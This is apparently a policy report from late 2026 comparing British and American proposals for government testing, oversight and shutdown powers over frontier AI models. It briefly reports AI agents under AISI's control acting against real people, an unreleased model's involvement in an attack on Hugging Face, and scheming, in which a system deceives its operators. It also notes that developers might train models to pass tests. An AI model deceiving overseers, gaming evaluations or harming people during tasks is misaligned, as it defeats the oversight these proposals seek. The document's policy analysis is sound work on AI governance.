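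The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, disagreed in its evidence that the law falls short. It told the committee that AI's challenges to privacy were complex but not "insurmountable under the current legislation", according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*. That is a reasonable defence of data protection law, which already gives the office powers over companies that misuse personal data. It does not extend to models that can attack computer networks, because no British regulator has the job of examining them before release.

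A broad bill would protect more people, but it would involve more departments, regulators and industries, and would probably take longer to pass. The Tony Blair Institute, the former prime minister's policy organisation, has favoured a narrow bill. A narrow bill could secure AISI's access to models sooner, but would leave discrimination, privacy and most questions of liability to later laws.

ControlAI's earlier plan was even simpler, with Parliament making AISI the regulator. Others want to strengthen the institute without making it the regulator. At an event in Parliament on 7 September, speakers called for a statutory footing for AISI and licences for advanced AI (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK needs regulation to tackle superintelligent AI, researchers, lawmakers say*).

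### Should the tester also be the regulator?

AISI's lack of power makes it easier for developers to be open with it. A company that lends the institute an unfiltered model gets an expert search for flaws and still decides when to launch. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in this way. If the testers could use their results to stop the launch, the company's lawyers would have good reason to supply only what the law required. Testers might get the right model but lose the informal help that makes a short evaluation useful, such as an engineer explaining why an agent keeps failing or suggesting a better way to attack the safeguards.

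Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, says the institute treads "a delicate path" between its work and growing calls for regulation. Enforcement would bring appeals and litigation, and researchers might have to spend months defending a single result in court.

However, AISI's lack of legal power did not protect its access to Mythos 5.1, and goodwill does not oblige a company to act on a bad test result. The Ada Lovelace Institute's main complaint is that AISI's work is disconnected from regulatory action, so identifying a risk does not necessarily lead to preventing it.

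A separate regulator might allow enforcement while preserving developers' trust in AISI, but the two bodies would have to decide what information to share. If AISI passed every serious finding to the regulator, developers would soon become as guarded with it as if the two were one body. If AISI kept its findings confidential, the regulator could approve a model that another part of the government knew to be dangerous. The Commons committee wants AISI's evidence to inform the limits that the regulator enforces, so its proposal would probably make AISI's dealings with developers less informal than they are now.

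Three other reasons for separating AISI from the regulator are stronger than trust. AISI's scientists could report an uncertain result without also having to decide whether it justified a ban. A developer could fight the regulator in court while its engineers continued to work with AISI. Someone outside AISI could also supervise its laboratory, whereas if AISI had been the regulator, it would have had to investigate itself after the July tests in which agents under its control acted against real people.

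Australia has made the same choice. On 10 November its government announced a new regulator for frontier AI, and its AI safety institute will provide the technical expertise (Piper Alderman, *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI*, 2026). An Australian parliamentary committee has since proposed a rule that could ease the trust problem. Regulators could not penalise a company on the basis of certain information it must report, though they could investigate independently (Piper Alderman, *Australia’s AI Inquiry*, 2026).

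Britain could apply the same principle to test results, so that a finding could delay a release but could not be used as evidence for a fine. Developers would then have one less reason for secrecy, but the biggest would remain, because a delay of several months can cost a frontier developer far more than most fines.

On balance, the case for keeping AISI and the regulator as separate bodies is stronger, provided that the law connects them. Parliament could give AISI a right of access and require the regulator to respond to each serious finding, with reasons, within a fixed time. Developers would trust AISI somewhat less, but it would no longer need their permission to begin testing, and its findings would reach a regulator with the power to act.

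### The Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill

The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced this bill, which ControlAI drafted, in September 2026. Sobel argued in Politics Home that nobody would control a superintelligent AI built with anything like today's methods, and that it would endanger the country that built it as much as any other. His bill therefore aims to prevent such systems from existing, whereas the Commons committee wants a regulator to decide which systems are safe enough to release.

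ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, the group's draft, contains no compute threshold for superintelligence. It defines a superintelligent system by its ability to seriously damage British security by neutralising or evading the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* quotes the same definition from the bill that Sobel introduced. Nobody can apply this test reliably before such a system exists, so the draft also regulates three kinds of "precursor":

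- **Resources**, starting with computing power. The Home Secretary could designate suppliers, who would have to record their customers, how much computing power each received and, as far as they knew, its purpose.
- **Skills**, namely the ability to hack, to manipulate people into harmful acts, to acquire money, or to develop weapons and other dangerous technology, in each case without meaningful human direction. Developers would have to take prescribed precautions against material improvements in these skills.
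- **Accelerants**, starting with automated AI research. Intentional work towards systems that carry out much of AI research with material autonomy would be a crime.

These provisions would affect today's developers. Suppose a London laboratory trained a model to become much better at breaking into computer networks autonomously. The draft treats work designed to materially improve such a skill as facilitating superintelligence, even if the model was nowhere near able to overpower the state. An individual could face life imprisonment, and a company could face a fine of £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater. The court would also have to order the model's weights forfeited and, unless they were needed as evidence, destroyed.

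Supporters can reply that a law that waits for a finished superintelligence would come too late. But the wording also covers some defensive work. Testers who train a model further at hacking, to see what someone who stole it could do, are trying to improve one of the four skills. The draft has no exemption for government testers and its prohibitions bind the Crown, so AISI could not be sure that its own research was lawful.

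The proposal gives all its enforcement powers to the Home Secretary and does not mention AISI. Inspectors could enter business premises, demand documents and explanations, and require a developer to let them operate and test any AI system. They could run their tests unobserved and forbid the company to keep the detailed results, which would make it harder for a developer to train a model to pass. They could also copy data they found, which might include the model's weights, although the inspection clause does not mention weights. The clause also does not require developers to provide a version of the model without safeguards.

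An inspector could visit a company that already had monitoring duties under the act, or one that the Home Secretary reasonably suspected of certain offences. Inspectors would not have a right to test every model before release, and developers would have no general duty to announce a new model or wait for a test result.

The Home Secretary would have two ways to stop work. A suspension notice requires a reasonable belief that someone has broken the law or is likely to, and a material risk of contributing to superintelligence. The notice must state how long it lasts, but the draft sets no maximum. An emergency direction requires only a dangerous level of one of the four skills and a need to act, even without a breach. It lasts up to six months, and the Home Secretary can renew it after laying reasons before Parliament. The draft provides no special appeal against either measure, so a developer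 would have to rely on the ordinary courts.

The Home Secretary could delegate enforcement to a public authority while remaining responsible for it. AISI would be an obvious candidate because of its expertise. Choosing it would revive ControlAI's earlier plan, with powers of search and suspension added. The draft also needs technical corrections. For example, the clause that sets the penalty for ignoring the prescribed precautions cites the wrong subsection.

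A backbencher introduced the bill as a private member's bill, without government backing. Such bills very rarely become law because they get little parliamentary time, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. The bill's second reading, the first debate on its principles, was scheduled for 13 November 2026, but it was unlikely to progress much further, according to Mondaq. Its main effect so far has been to make the government state its opposition.

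### The "kill switch" amendments

Sobel and ControlAI had already tried to add AI powers to a government bill, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which aims to strengthen the defences of essential services and their suppliers. This route is more promising because the government finds time for its own legislation. Sobel's amendment, proposed in spring 2026 with the support of 11 MPs, would let a Secretary of State shut down data centres or AI systems that posed a catastrophic risk to lives, essential services or national security.

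Data centre operators would have to install shutdown mechanisms and practise using them, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. After an incident, they would have to reduce the risk and introduce monitoring before they could resume. The government would give as much notice as possible, and an operator could challenge the decision in the High Court. This route of appeal is clearer than what ControlAI's other draft offers, though a court case may be too slow to be of much use in a short emergency.

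In the Lords, the Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones proposed a similar amendment. He called it a "vital safety net" for use only as a last resort, according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*. The government has rejected the idea of a kill switch. In mid-October the Commons committee still described the protections in the cyber bill as proposals.

As reported, these amendments give ministers the power to stop a system without giving anyone a new right to test it. A minister would need to know that a model was dangerous, and much of that knowledge would still come from AISI's voluntary work. The main British proposals divide the powers as follows:

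| Proposal | Who holds the powers | Access to models | Power to stop | Latest dated status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commons committee's bill | New regulator, with evidence from AISI | Statutory access | Training, testing, deployment and running services | Recommended 18 November 2026 |
| Ada Lovelace Institute's plan | Dedicated regulator | Compelled access for testing | Conditions on release, intervention after harm | Published 13 July 2026 |
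| Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill | Home Secretary, who may delegate | During inspections | Suspension notices and emergency directions | Second reading scheduled for 13 November 2026 |
| Cyber bill amendments | Secretary of State | No reported right to test | Emergency shutdown of data centres and AI systems | Proposed in spring and September 2026, without government support |

### Reaching developers abroad

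Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so Parliament can regulate much of its work directly. Foreign developers are harder to reach. ControlAI's draft of the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill creates an offence only if a substantial part of the activity takes place in the UK. An American company could be liable for work it directed at a London office, but not for a model it trained and ran entirely in Texas. A strict law of this kind might therefore persuade a company to move a project abroad without making it any safer.

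A law could reach further by making access to the British market conditional on testing. Australia plans to do this, and its proposed protections would apply to every frontier AI company that wishes to operate there, wherever its headquarters are. Under a British version, a company without a UK office could still refuse to submit its model, but it could not then lawfully sell the model to British customers. The condition could also cover what a developer does before a model goes on sale. Although Parliament could not order a developer in Texas to pause, it could ban British sales of any model whose developer had not documented its training and reported its incidents.

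This leverage depends on how much the company wants British customers. Most developers would probably accept two weeks of testing, but if it took six months, a company might launch elsewhere first. British businesses and cyber defenders would then have to work with older models while attackers abroad used the new one.

A market rule would not have given AISI early access to Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic initially released that model only to American organisations. The British duty would have begun when Anthropic wanted to offer the model in Britain, after it was already in use elsewhere. Open-weight models pose a different problem because anyone can download them. The Commons committee notes that Chinese developers are producing more of these models and that such models are difficult to control after release. A British regulator could act against a local company that hosted one, but it would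 have little power over a foreign developer with no business in Britain.

The hardest case is a developer whose own government forbids it to share a model. In September the White House reportedly asked, rather than ordered, OpenAI and Anthropic to make British testers wait for access. A request does not override a legal duty, so under a British access law either company could have replied that it had to submit the model before selling it in the UK. The White House might then have relented or issued an order, but the conflict would at least have been public.

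During the June export ban on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a British law requiring model access would have forced Anthropic to choose between breaking American law and withholding the models from Britain. Anthropic would almost certainly have withheld them, and a fine would have punished it for the American government's decision. A fairer rule would exempt developers from penalties while foreign law prevents disclosure, but still bar them from selling an untested model in Britain.

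That rule would keep an untested model off the British market, but it would not help AISI learn what the model could do. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Government must set out strategy to achieve sovereign AI capabilities* had already warned in July that Britain "may not be able to count on its allies" for critical technologies, citing the American restrictions on AI models. More domestic capability would eventually reduce Britain's dependence on allies, but it would not give British testers access to American models.

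Governments could instead agree to accept each other's tests. The Australian parliamentary committee suggests that companies training models abroad could meet its requirements through the international network of AI safety institutes. Britain would then rely on the US centre's tests of an American model when the model could not leave the United States. AISI would need to see enough of the evidence to judge the findings, which would also require the US government's consent.

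## United States: bills requiring government tests before release

Most of the developers that a British law would struggle to reach are American, and Congress could bind them directly by passing a testing duty. No such duty existed in early December 2026. The June executive order invites developers to share new models with the government but lets them refuse. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, acknowledged that good actors had cooperated after Anthropic announced Mythos, but warned that "we cannot trust that that will always be the norm" (Office of Rep. Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*).

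Members of Congress had proposed compulsory review before. A bill from December 2024 would have created an AI Safety Review Office and banned the deployment of risky models, according to AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024). It lapsed when that Congress ended two weeks later. Three more recent proposals would each assign testing to a different body: the National Security Agency (NSA), the Department of Energy or CAISI.

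### The American AI Security Act

Gottheimer announced this bill on 18 September 2026 and introduced it on 10 November with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican. It went to the House committees on Energy and Commerce and on Intelligence.

The bill applies to "covered foundation models". Foundation models are general-purpose models that developers can adapt for many products. The Commerce Department would write the detailed regulations with the Defense Department, the NSA and other officials, according to MeriTalk. Reports of the bill mention no compute or spending threshold, so which models it covers may depend heavily on those regulations. The June order uses classified benchmarks to decide which models qualify, as Mondaq's *AI* (2026) explains. If Commerce took the same approach, a developer could not tell from the published rules whether they covered its model.

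A developer would have to submit a covered model before its first release, and again before deploying a substantially modified version. The NSA would get access to the model, along with information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* describes the access as "full", which could mean anything from unlimited queries to a copy of the weights.

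The NSA would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The reported list does not include loss of control. A model that deceived its operators but had only modest hacking skills might pass, even though AISI treats such deception as a central concern.

Each review would last 30 days, and the NSA could extend it once by another 30. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before releasing the model, so they would be much more like licence conditions than advice. But if the government did not finish the review in time, the developer could release the model anyway.

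### One model, two outcomes

Suppose the act is in force and a developer submits a new model on 1 March 2027. The model is good at finding software flaws, so the NSA uses its extension. The NSA might then finish the review and recommend a stronger cyber filter and stricter checks on customers, or the testers might run out of time.

| Date | The NSA finishes | The NSA does not finish |
|---|---|---|
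| 1 March | The developer provides the model and documents | The developer provides the model and documents |
| 31 March | The first 30 days end and the NSA extends the review | The first 30 days end and the NSA extends the review |
| 20 April | The NSA makes its two recommendations | Testing continues |
| 30 April | The developer is still making the changes | The 60 days end without recommendations |
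| 1 May | The developer is still making the changes | The developer may release the model |
| 10 May | The developer completes the changes and may release the model | The model may already have been on sale for nine days |

The 60-day limit applies to the review but not to the work that follows, so the model the agency assessed reaches the public later than the one it didn't. The unassessed model also goes on sale without the stronger filter. Even if the testers had already seen a worrying result by 30 April, the developer would no longer have to wait for them once the deadline passed. The government would then have to use another power, such as the export controls it applied to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June.

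A developer might therefore benefit from answering the NSA's questions slowly. Congress could remove that incentive by pausing the time limit while the agency waits for information the developer owes it. Congress would also need to specify who decides whether the developer has carried out a recommendation, since one such as "strengthen the cyber filter" leaves much room for disagreement.

### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

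Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced this bill on 29 September 2025. It covers AI systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as California's law. The Energy Department would have 90 days from enactment to set up a testing programme, which every developer of a covered system would have to join.

The bill is unusually specific about access. On request, a developer would have to provide materials that could include the system's code, training data, weights, and details of its architecture and training. The department would run classified tests, including attempts to defeat the safeguards, and give the developer a formal report on the likelihood of serious incidents. These incidents include loss of control and scheming, in which a system deceives its operators to pursue its own goals.

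The bill would bar anyone from deploying a covered system without meeting the duty to take part, and violations would carry a penalty of at least $1 million a day. The ban depends on participation, and the bill does not expressly let the department forbid a release because of a bad result. It also sets no deadline for completing a test. A developer that had handed over everything and was still waiting for its report could argue that it had complied and was free to release. The department could answer that participation means taking part until the test is finished.

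The senators designed the programme partly to gather evidence for a later law. Within 360 days of enactment, the Energy Department would have to recommend a permanent oversight system to Congress. It would also have to develop options for dealing with superintelligence, up to nationalisation. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

### OpenAI's framework

The third design, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), is a proposal by OpenAI, a company whose models would be among the first that the law covered. It is dated 2 June, the day President Trump signed the executive order, and OpenAI announced it the next day in *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026).

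OpenAI wants Congress to build up CAISI before giving it new duties. The centre would get a permanent basis in law, more money, faster hiring and access to classified computers, and its director would report to the Commerce Secretary or another senior cabinet member. After that, the most capable models would need a CAISI evaluation before public release.

CAISI would assess the model's capabilities, safeguards and remaining risk, and recommend improvements. It could not approve or block a release, but the developer would have to publish the findings and explain how it had responded. If CAISI missed its statutory deadline because it lacked staff or equipment, the developer could release the model "without penalty". OpenAI does not suggest how long the deadline should be.

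Khan's (2026) critique, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, which shares OpenAI's title, compares the result to "a well-funded government red team wired to a disclosure requirement". (A red team attacks a system to find its weaknesses.) Khan considers publicity before release and liability for severe harm afterwards a workable combination for most risks. It is much weaker against catastrophes, because a lawsuit cannot undo a biological attack.

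Khan also objects that the duty would be weakest when CAISI was busiest, and suggests a time-limited extension instead of automatic release. Gottheimer's bill already includes one extension, but after 60 days it would allow release by default, as OpenAI's proposal would.

OpenAI proposes one consequence for skipping evaluation. Federal agencies would have to stop using frontier systems that had not undergone a recognised safety evaluation. A developer that released its model after a missed deadline might lose government customers until someone completed the tests. That could matter a great deal to a company with large federal contracts but hardly at all to one that sells mainly to consumers.

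In return for these duties, OpenAI wants federal law to override state laws on the same risks. Khan warns that Congress could override state laws immediately, while CAISI might need years to develop its methods. California's law already applies, so overriding it too soon would remove working rules before their replacement was ready.

Eight days after OpenAI published its framework, Anthropic proposed a system modelled on aviation safety, in which the government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed its tests. Two leading developers therefore accept compulsory testing but disagree about whether the government should be able to act on the results.

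| Design | Tester | What the tester gets | Effect of a bad result | If the government is late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | NSA | Model access and information on training, safety tests and deployment plans | Release generally depends on carrying out recommendations | Developer may release after 30 or 60 days |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Energy Department | Materials on request, including code, data and weights | Formal report, with no express veto | No deadline and no right to release by default |
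| OpenAI's framework | CAISI | A pre-release evaluation of the model and its safeguards | Developer decides, and publishes the findings and its response | Developer may release without penalty |

### Why the choice of tester matters

To find out whether a model would help someone build a weapon, testers need to know which information is dangerous, and much of that knowledge is classified. Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. The NSA has cleared staff and deep knowledge of cyberattacks. The Energy Department oversees the nuclear weapons laboratories, which have classified knowledge and some of the world's fastest supercomputers.

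CAISI has more direct experience of testing frontier models, but would have to borrow much of this expertise. Khan notes that its staff would need clearances, and that agencies outside the Commerce Department would need a way to contribute secret material to its tests. Money is a lesser obstacle. According to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*, a draft bill of June 2026 would have authorised $100 million a year for the centre, ten times its current appropriation. Running a finished model takes much less computing power than training one, so Khan expects the main costs to be classified computing facilities and specialist staff, whom the developers can pay more.

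Many of the best candidates will also have worked for the companies they would be testing. Khan therefore wants rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, which OpenAI's proposal does not specify. All three agencies face this problem, though the NSA and the weapons laboratories can use existing staff for work that does not require experience at an AI company.

Publication matters most when the tester cannot block a release. If CAISI finds a serious flaw under OpenAI's framework, customers, journalists and investors have to press the company to fix it, and they can do so only if they know about the flaw. Under Gottheimer's bill, the NSA could work in secret and still get the flaw fixed, because the company would have to hold the release. But outsiders would struggle to tell whether the agency had tested thoroughly, treated companies equally or made reasonable demands.

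The NSA also has a conflict of interest that the other two bodies largely avoid. It breaks into foreign computer systems as well as protecting American ones, so a model that finds new software flaws is both a danger and a useful tool to it. The agency might learn of a capability that it would rather exploit than have the developer suppress. It could also use the review to learn how a company's product works before foreign customers and governments start using it. Even if the NSA never did either, some foreign customers would suspect that it had.

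None of the three is safe from political pressure. The president can remove CAISI's director, as the White House did in April, and the administration later stopped the centre from publishing its model assessments. The NSA is part of the Defense Department and the Energy Secretary is a cabinet member, so both also answer to the president. OpenAI's framework partly protects publication by making the developer responsible for it, but the developer would then choose what to emphasise.

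A joint arrangement would probably work better than any single agency. CAISI could run the evaluation and write an unclassified summary, while specialists from the NSA and the weapons laboratories handled the tests that require classified knowledge. The TRAINS Taskforce already brings in specialists from other agencies in a similar way, by agreement. A statute could require those agencies to provide staff within the review period and specify who settles disagreements between them.

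### Objections and replies

The most obvious drawback is delay. A 60-day review would last about half as long as frontier cyber capabilities take to double, at the pace AISI estimated in spring 2026. Defenders would go without the new model during the review, and a foreign competitor might release its own. Gottheimer replies that his bill "isn't about stopping AI or stifling innovation", New Jersey 101.5 reports. Developers could reduce the delay by submitting a model while they completed their own tests. The duty to resubmit after "substantial" modifications could be more burdensome, because companies update their models often. OpenAI's proposal for clear re-evaluation thresholds would help.

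A related objection is that the government has too few testers. Khan counts roughly five frontier developers. If each submitted six new or substantially modified models a year, the agency would receive 30. It would have between two and three reviews in progress on average if each took 30 days (30 × 30 ÷ 365), and about five if each took 60. That seems manageable for a well-staffed agency, but developers tend to release models in clusters because they respond to one another, so several might arrive in the same week. The agency would need enough staff for the busiest month, or it would repeatedly miss deadlines when competition was most intense.

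The risk of political misuse is harder to dismiss. The June export controls showed that an administration could take a company's newest models off the market without publishing its evidence, and a review law might give officials a more convenient way to do the same to a company they disliked. The senators who objected to the June controls still asked for legislation with clear standards, in a letter on Senator Schiff's website. A statute would improve on the June process if it provided for published criteria, written reasons and a quick appeal, but might not if it merely allowed the NSA to make recommendations on secret grounds.

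This makes release by default look better. It allows an unassessed model to be released when the agency is short of staff, but it also prevents officials from blocking a release by failing to act. Congress could keep that protection and still handle exceptional cases by letting the agency ask a judge for more time if it has evidence of a specific danger. A staff shortage would not be a sufficient reason for an extension.

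Developers also worry about their trade secrets. In 2016 a group called the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools that experts traced to the NSA, and criminals used one of them in the WannaCry attack that disrupted British hospitals the following year. An agency that couldn't protect its own most sensitive tools can't guarantee the security of a company's model weights. Federal law makes it a crime for officials to disclose trade secrets without authorisation, but that would do little to help a developer whose weights had been stolen. It would be safer for government testers to work on the developer's machines through a secure connection and take away results instead of weights. This would make it harder to use classified material, so the most sensitive tests might still require a government facility.

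Even a perfect review before release would miss dangers that arise inside the company. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) reports that the July attack on Hugging Face involved a model OpenAI had not released. Gottheimer's bill would therefore not yet have required OpenAI to submit the model.

OpenAI proposes that certified outside organisations periodically assess security, monitoring and the use of highly capable models inside the company. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill lets the Energy Department request materials without waiting for a release, but its ban applies only to deployment. A stronger rule would require a developer to notify the tester when a model passed a set capability level in internal tests, whether or not the developer planned to sell it. Reviewers would then start with the models most likely to cause harm before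 release.

### Compelled speech and prior restraint

Because no federal law yet compels these tests, the constitutional arguments draw on older cases about advertising, computer code, inspections and pesticides.

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as its power to restrict it. OpenAI's framework is more open to a challenge on these grounds than the two bills, because publishing a report clearly involves speech, while giving a tester confidential access to a model involves little.

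The government would rely on *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), in which the Supreme Court let Ohio require lawyers to disclose certain facts about fees in their advertisements. Under that case, the state can generally make businesses disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about their services if the duty is reasonable and not too burdensome. Developers would cite *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), in which the Court refused to apply that lenient test to a California law requiring pregnancy clinics to post notices about state-funded services, including abortion. They would also cite *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), in which a federal appeals court held that California probably could not make social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech and misinformation. That court covers California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based.

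A statement that a model completed 12 of 20 hacking tasks has a good chance of counting as factual, but a claim that the model poses a catastrophic risk is more open to challenge because experts may disagree about what the same results mean. Congress could avoid much of the problem by having CAISI publish its own findings, since the government would then be speaking for itself.

Blocking a release raises the separate issue of prior restraint, a government ban on speech before it takes place. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Developers could argue that a model deserves the same protection, and that the NSA would be acting as a censor. The government could reply that people cannot read billions of numerical weights as they read source code, and that the law regulates what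 a product can do. *Junger* does not settle the matter, because it concerned encryption software that a professor wanted to post online.

If a court treated release as speech, the review deadline would matter legally. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a film censorship system partly because it did not ensure a prompt decision. The Court required the censor to either issue a licence or go to court within a short, fixed period. Gottheimer's time limit and release by default would satisfy part of that test. A recommendation that held up a release indefinitely, without a prompt ruling from a judge, would be much harder to defend.

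### Searches

The Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that workplace safety inspectors generally needed a warrant if the owner refused them entry. But under *New York v. Burger* (1987), the government can inspect businesses in closely regulated industries without a warrant if it has a substantial interest, the inspections are necessary, and the rules limit inspectors' discretion.

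The government would probably argue that pre-release testing is not a search of this kind, because a developer would be submitting its model as a condition of sale, just as a drug company has to submit evidence before it can sell a new medicine. If that argument failed, the government could invoke the exception for closely regulated industries. But in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) the Court counted only four such industries: alcohol, firearms, mining and vehicle scrapyards. It declined to add hotels, despite the many rules that apply to them, so extending the exception to frontier AI would be difficult.

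In *Patel*, the Court struck down a Los Angeles rule that let police inspect hotel guest records on demand, because owners could not get a neutral decision-maker to review the demand before they faced punishment for refusing. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would be vulnerable to a similar challenge, because a developer that objected to a request for its training data could owe at least $90 million by the end of a 90-day court case. Congress could address this by suspending the fines while a judge considers a reasonable objection, and by setting a short timetable so that developers do not use objections to avoid testing.

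Customers' data would need separate protection. In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that police carried out a search when they used a warrant to make Google hand over location data for phones near a crime scene, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). The ruling has little bearing on a company's own model weights, but it would matter more if an agency asked for logs of users' conversations to see how people misused a model, especially if that agency was the NSA.

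### Trade secrets as property

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property that it takes for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can count as such property. Monsanto had given pesticide data to the Environmental Protection Agency, which could use it to assess competitors' products and disclose some of it to the public. The Court found that this could be a taking where the law had promised confidentiality when Monsanto submitted the data. It found no taking where Monsanto had known in advance that the agency might use or disclose the data, and had submitted it anyway to get a product registered.

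A testing law could therefore specify exactly what the government would do with developers' secrets, and make submission a condition of selling a frontier model. *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021) offers some support for this approach. The Court held that California had taken farmers' property by giving union organisers a right to enter it, but said the government could still require access for reasonable safety inspections as a condition of a licence or permit.

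Developers have good answers to this. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court said that selling produce was not a special benefit that the government could grant in exchange for giving up constitutional rights. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), an appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish tobacco companies' ingredient lists. The state could not make the companies give up their recipes merely for the right to sell cigarettes there. An AI developer could make the same argument about its weights and training methods.

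Confidential testing would preserve most of a secret's value, but publication could destroy it. The government's position would be weakest if it promised secrecy and then published the material or passed it to a competitor. Even then, *Monsanto* suggests that the usual remedy is compensation rather than an order stopping the programme, so the tests could continue while taxpayers paid for the loss. Of the three designs, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill could require the most compensation, because it lets the government collect the weights themselves.

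### Prospects in Congress

Both bills will expire with the current Congress on 3 January 2027 unless they pass first. Gottheimer introduced his bill only eight weeks before that date, so he will almost certainly have to reintroduce it.

The next Congress should be more receptive. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). But most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so at least four Republicans would have to vote with the Democrats. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 31 more votes in the House and 11 more in the Senate if everyone voted.

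President Trump might veto such a bill. He has encouraged the industry to police itself and has "bristled at anything that could hinder" it, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports bipartisan support for binding rules on frontier models but describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain under divided government.

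Gottheimer wants to start with national security and critical infrastructure, where agreement may be easiest. A fellow Democrat, Representative Ted Lieu of California, who joins the party's House leadership in January, is drafting a competing bill. Broadband Breakfast quotes him as calling it "a strong AI testing, auditing and disclosure bill".

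## United States: the FRONTIER Act and licensed private assessors

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would rely on private assessors instead of expanding the government's own testing staff. The Commerce Department would license independent verification organisations (IVOs) to assess developers' safety measures, and the largest developers would have to hire one. The government would intervene directly only if it found an imminent catastrophic risk.

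Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. The Los Angeles Times commentary *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) calls it the strongest and most comprehensive federal proposal so far. It is certainly the most comprehensive, but the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would give the government more access to models, and Gottheimer's more say over their release.

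### The June draft and the bills that followed

The FRONTIER Act grew out of a much larger proposal, the Great American AI Act, which Obernolte and Trahan published as a 269-page discussion draft on 4 June. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) covers CAISI in its opening sections, before it sets out any duties on developers. The draft would have established the centre in law, given it $300 million over three years and put it in charge of oversight, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

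Companies that had trained a frontier model and earned more than $500 million a year would have had to publish safety plans and hire licensed auditors every six months. Those duties, along with a ban on state laws about how developers build models, would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them.

Two technology trade associations supported the draft, while consumer groups and the AFL-CIO, the main US trade union federation, objected to its ban on state laws. The House Democrats' AI commission opposed the draft within hours (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). The commission's co-chairs, who include Ted Lieu, said it "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue" (Hendrix, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 2026).

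The draft might have had to pass through eight House committees as a single bill, so its sponsors split it up. Eleven bills containing most of the package cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). A separate bill, H.R. 9363, would establish CAISI in law with $20 million a year, twice its current appropriation but a fifth of what the draft offered. The draft's safety rules for developers became the FRONTIER Act.

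### Three tiers of developer

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) divides developers into three tiers. Duties accumulate from tier to tier, so a company in the top tier has all of them.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new or substantially modified model; report critical safety incidents |
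| Large frontier developer | A frontier developer with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the past 36 months | Register; publish and follow a frontier AI framework; undergo an annual audit; send Commerce regular summaries of risks from internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | A frontier developer with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period | Hire an IVO for continuing assessment |

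A company must meet both financial thresholds to move up a tier. A laboratory that spent $12 billion on AI over three years but earned only $40 million, because it kept its best model for its own research, would stay in the lowest tier. It would have no duty to write a framework or undergo an audit, even though a model in heavy internal use may be as dangerous as one on sale. The bill counts the revenue of affiliated companies, so this gap applies mainly to independent laboratories. The Commerce Department could raise any of the thresholds but not lower them.

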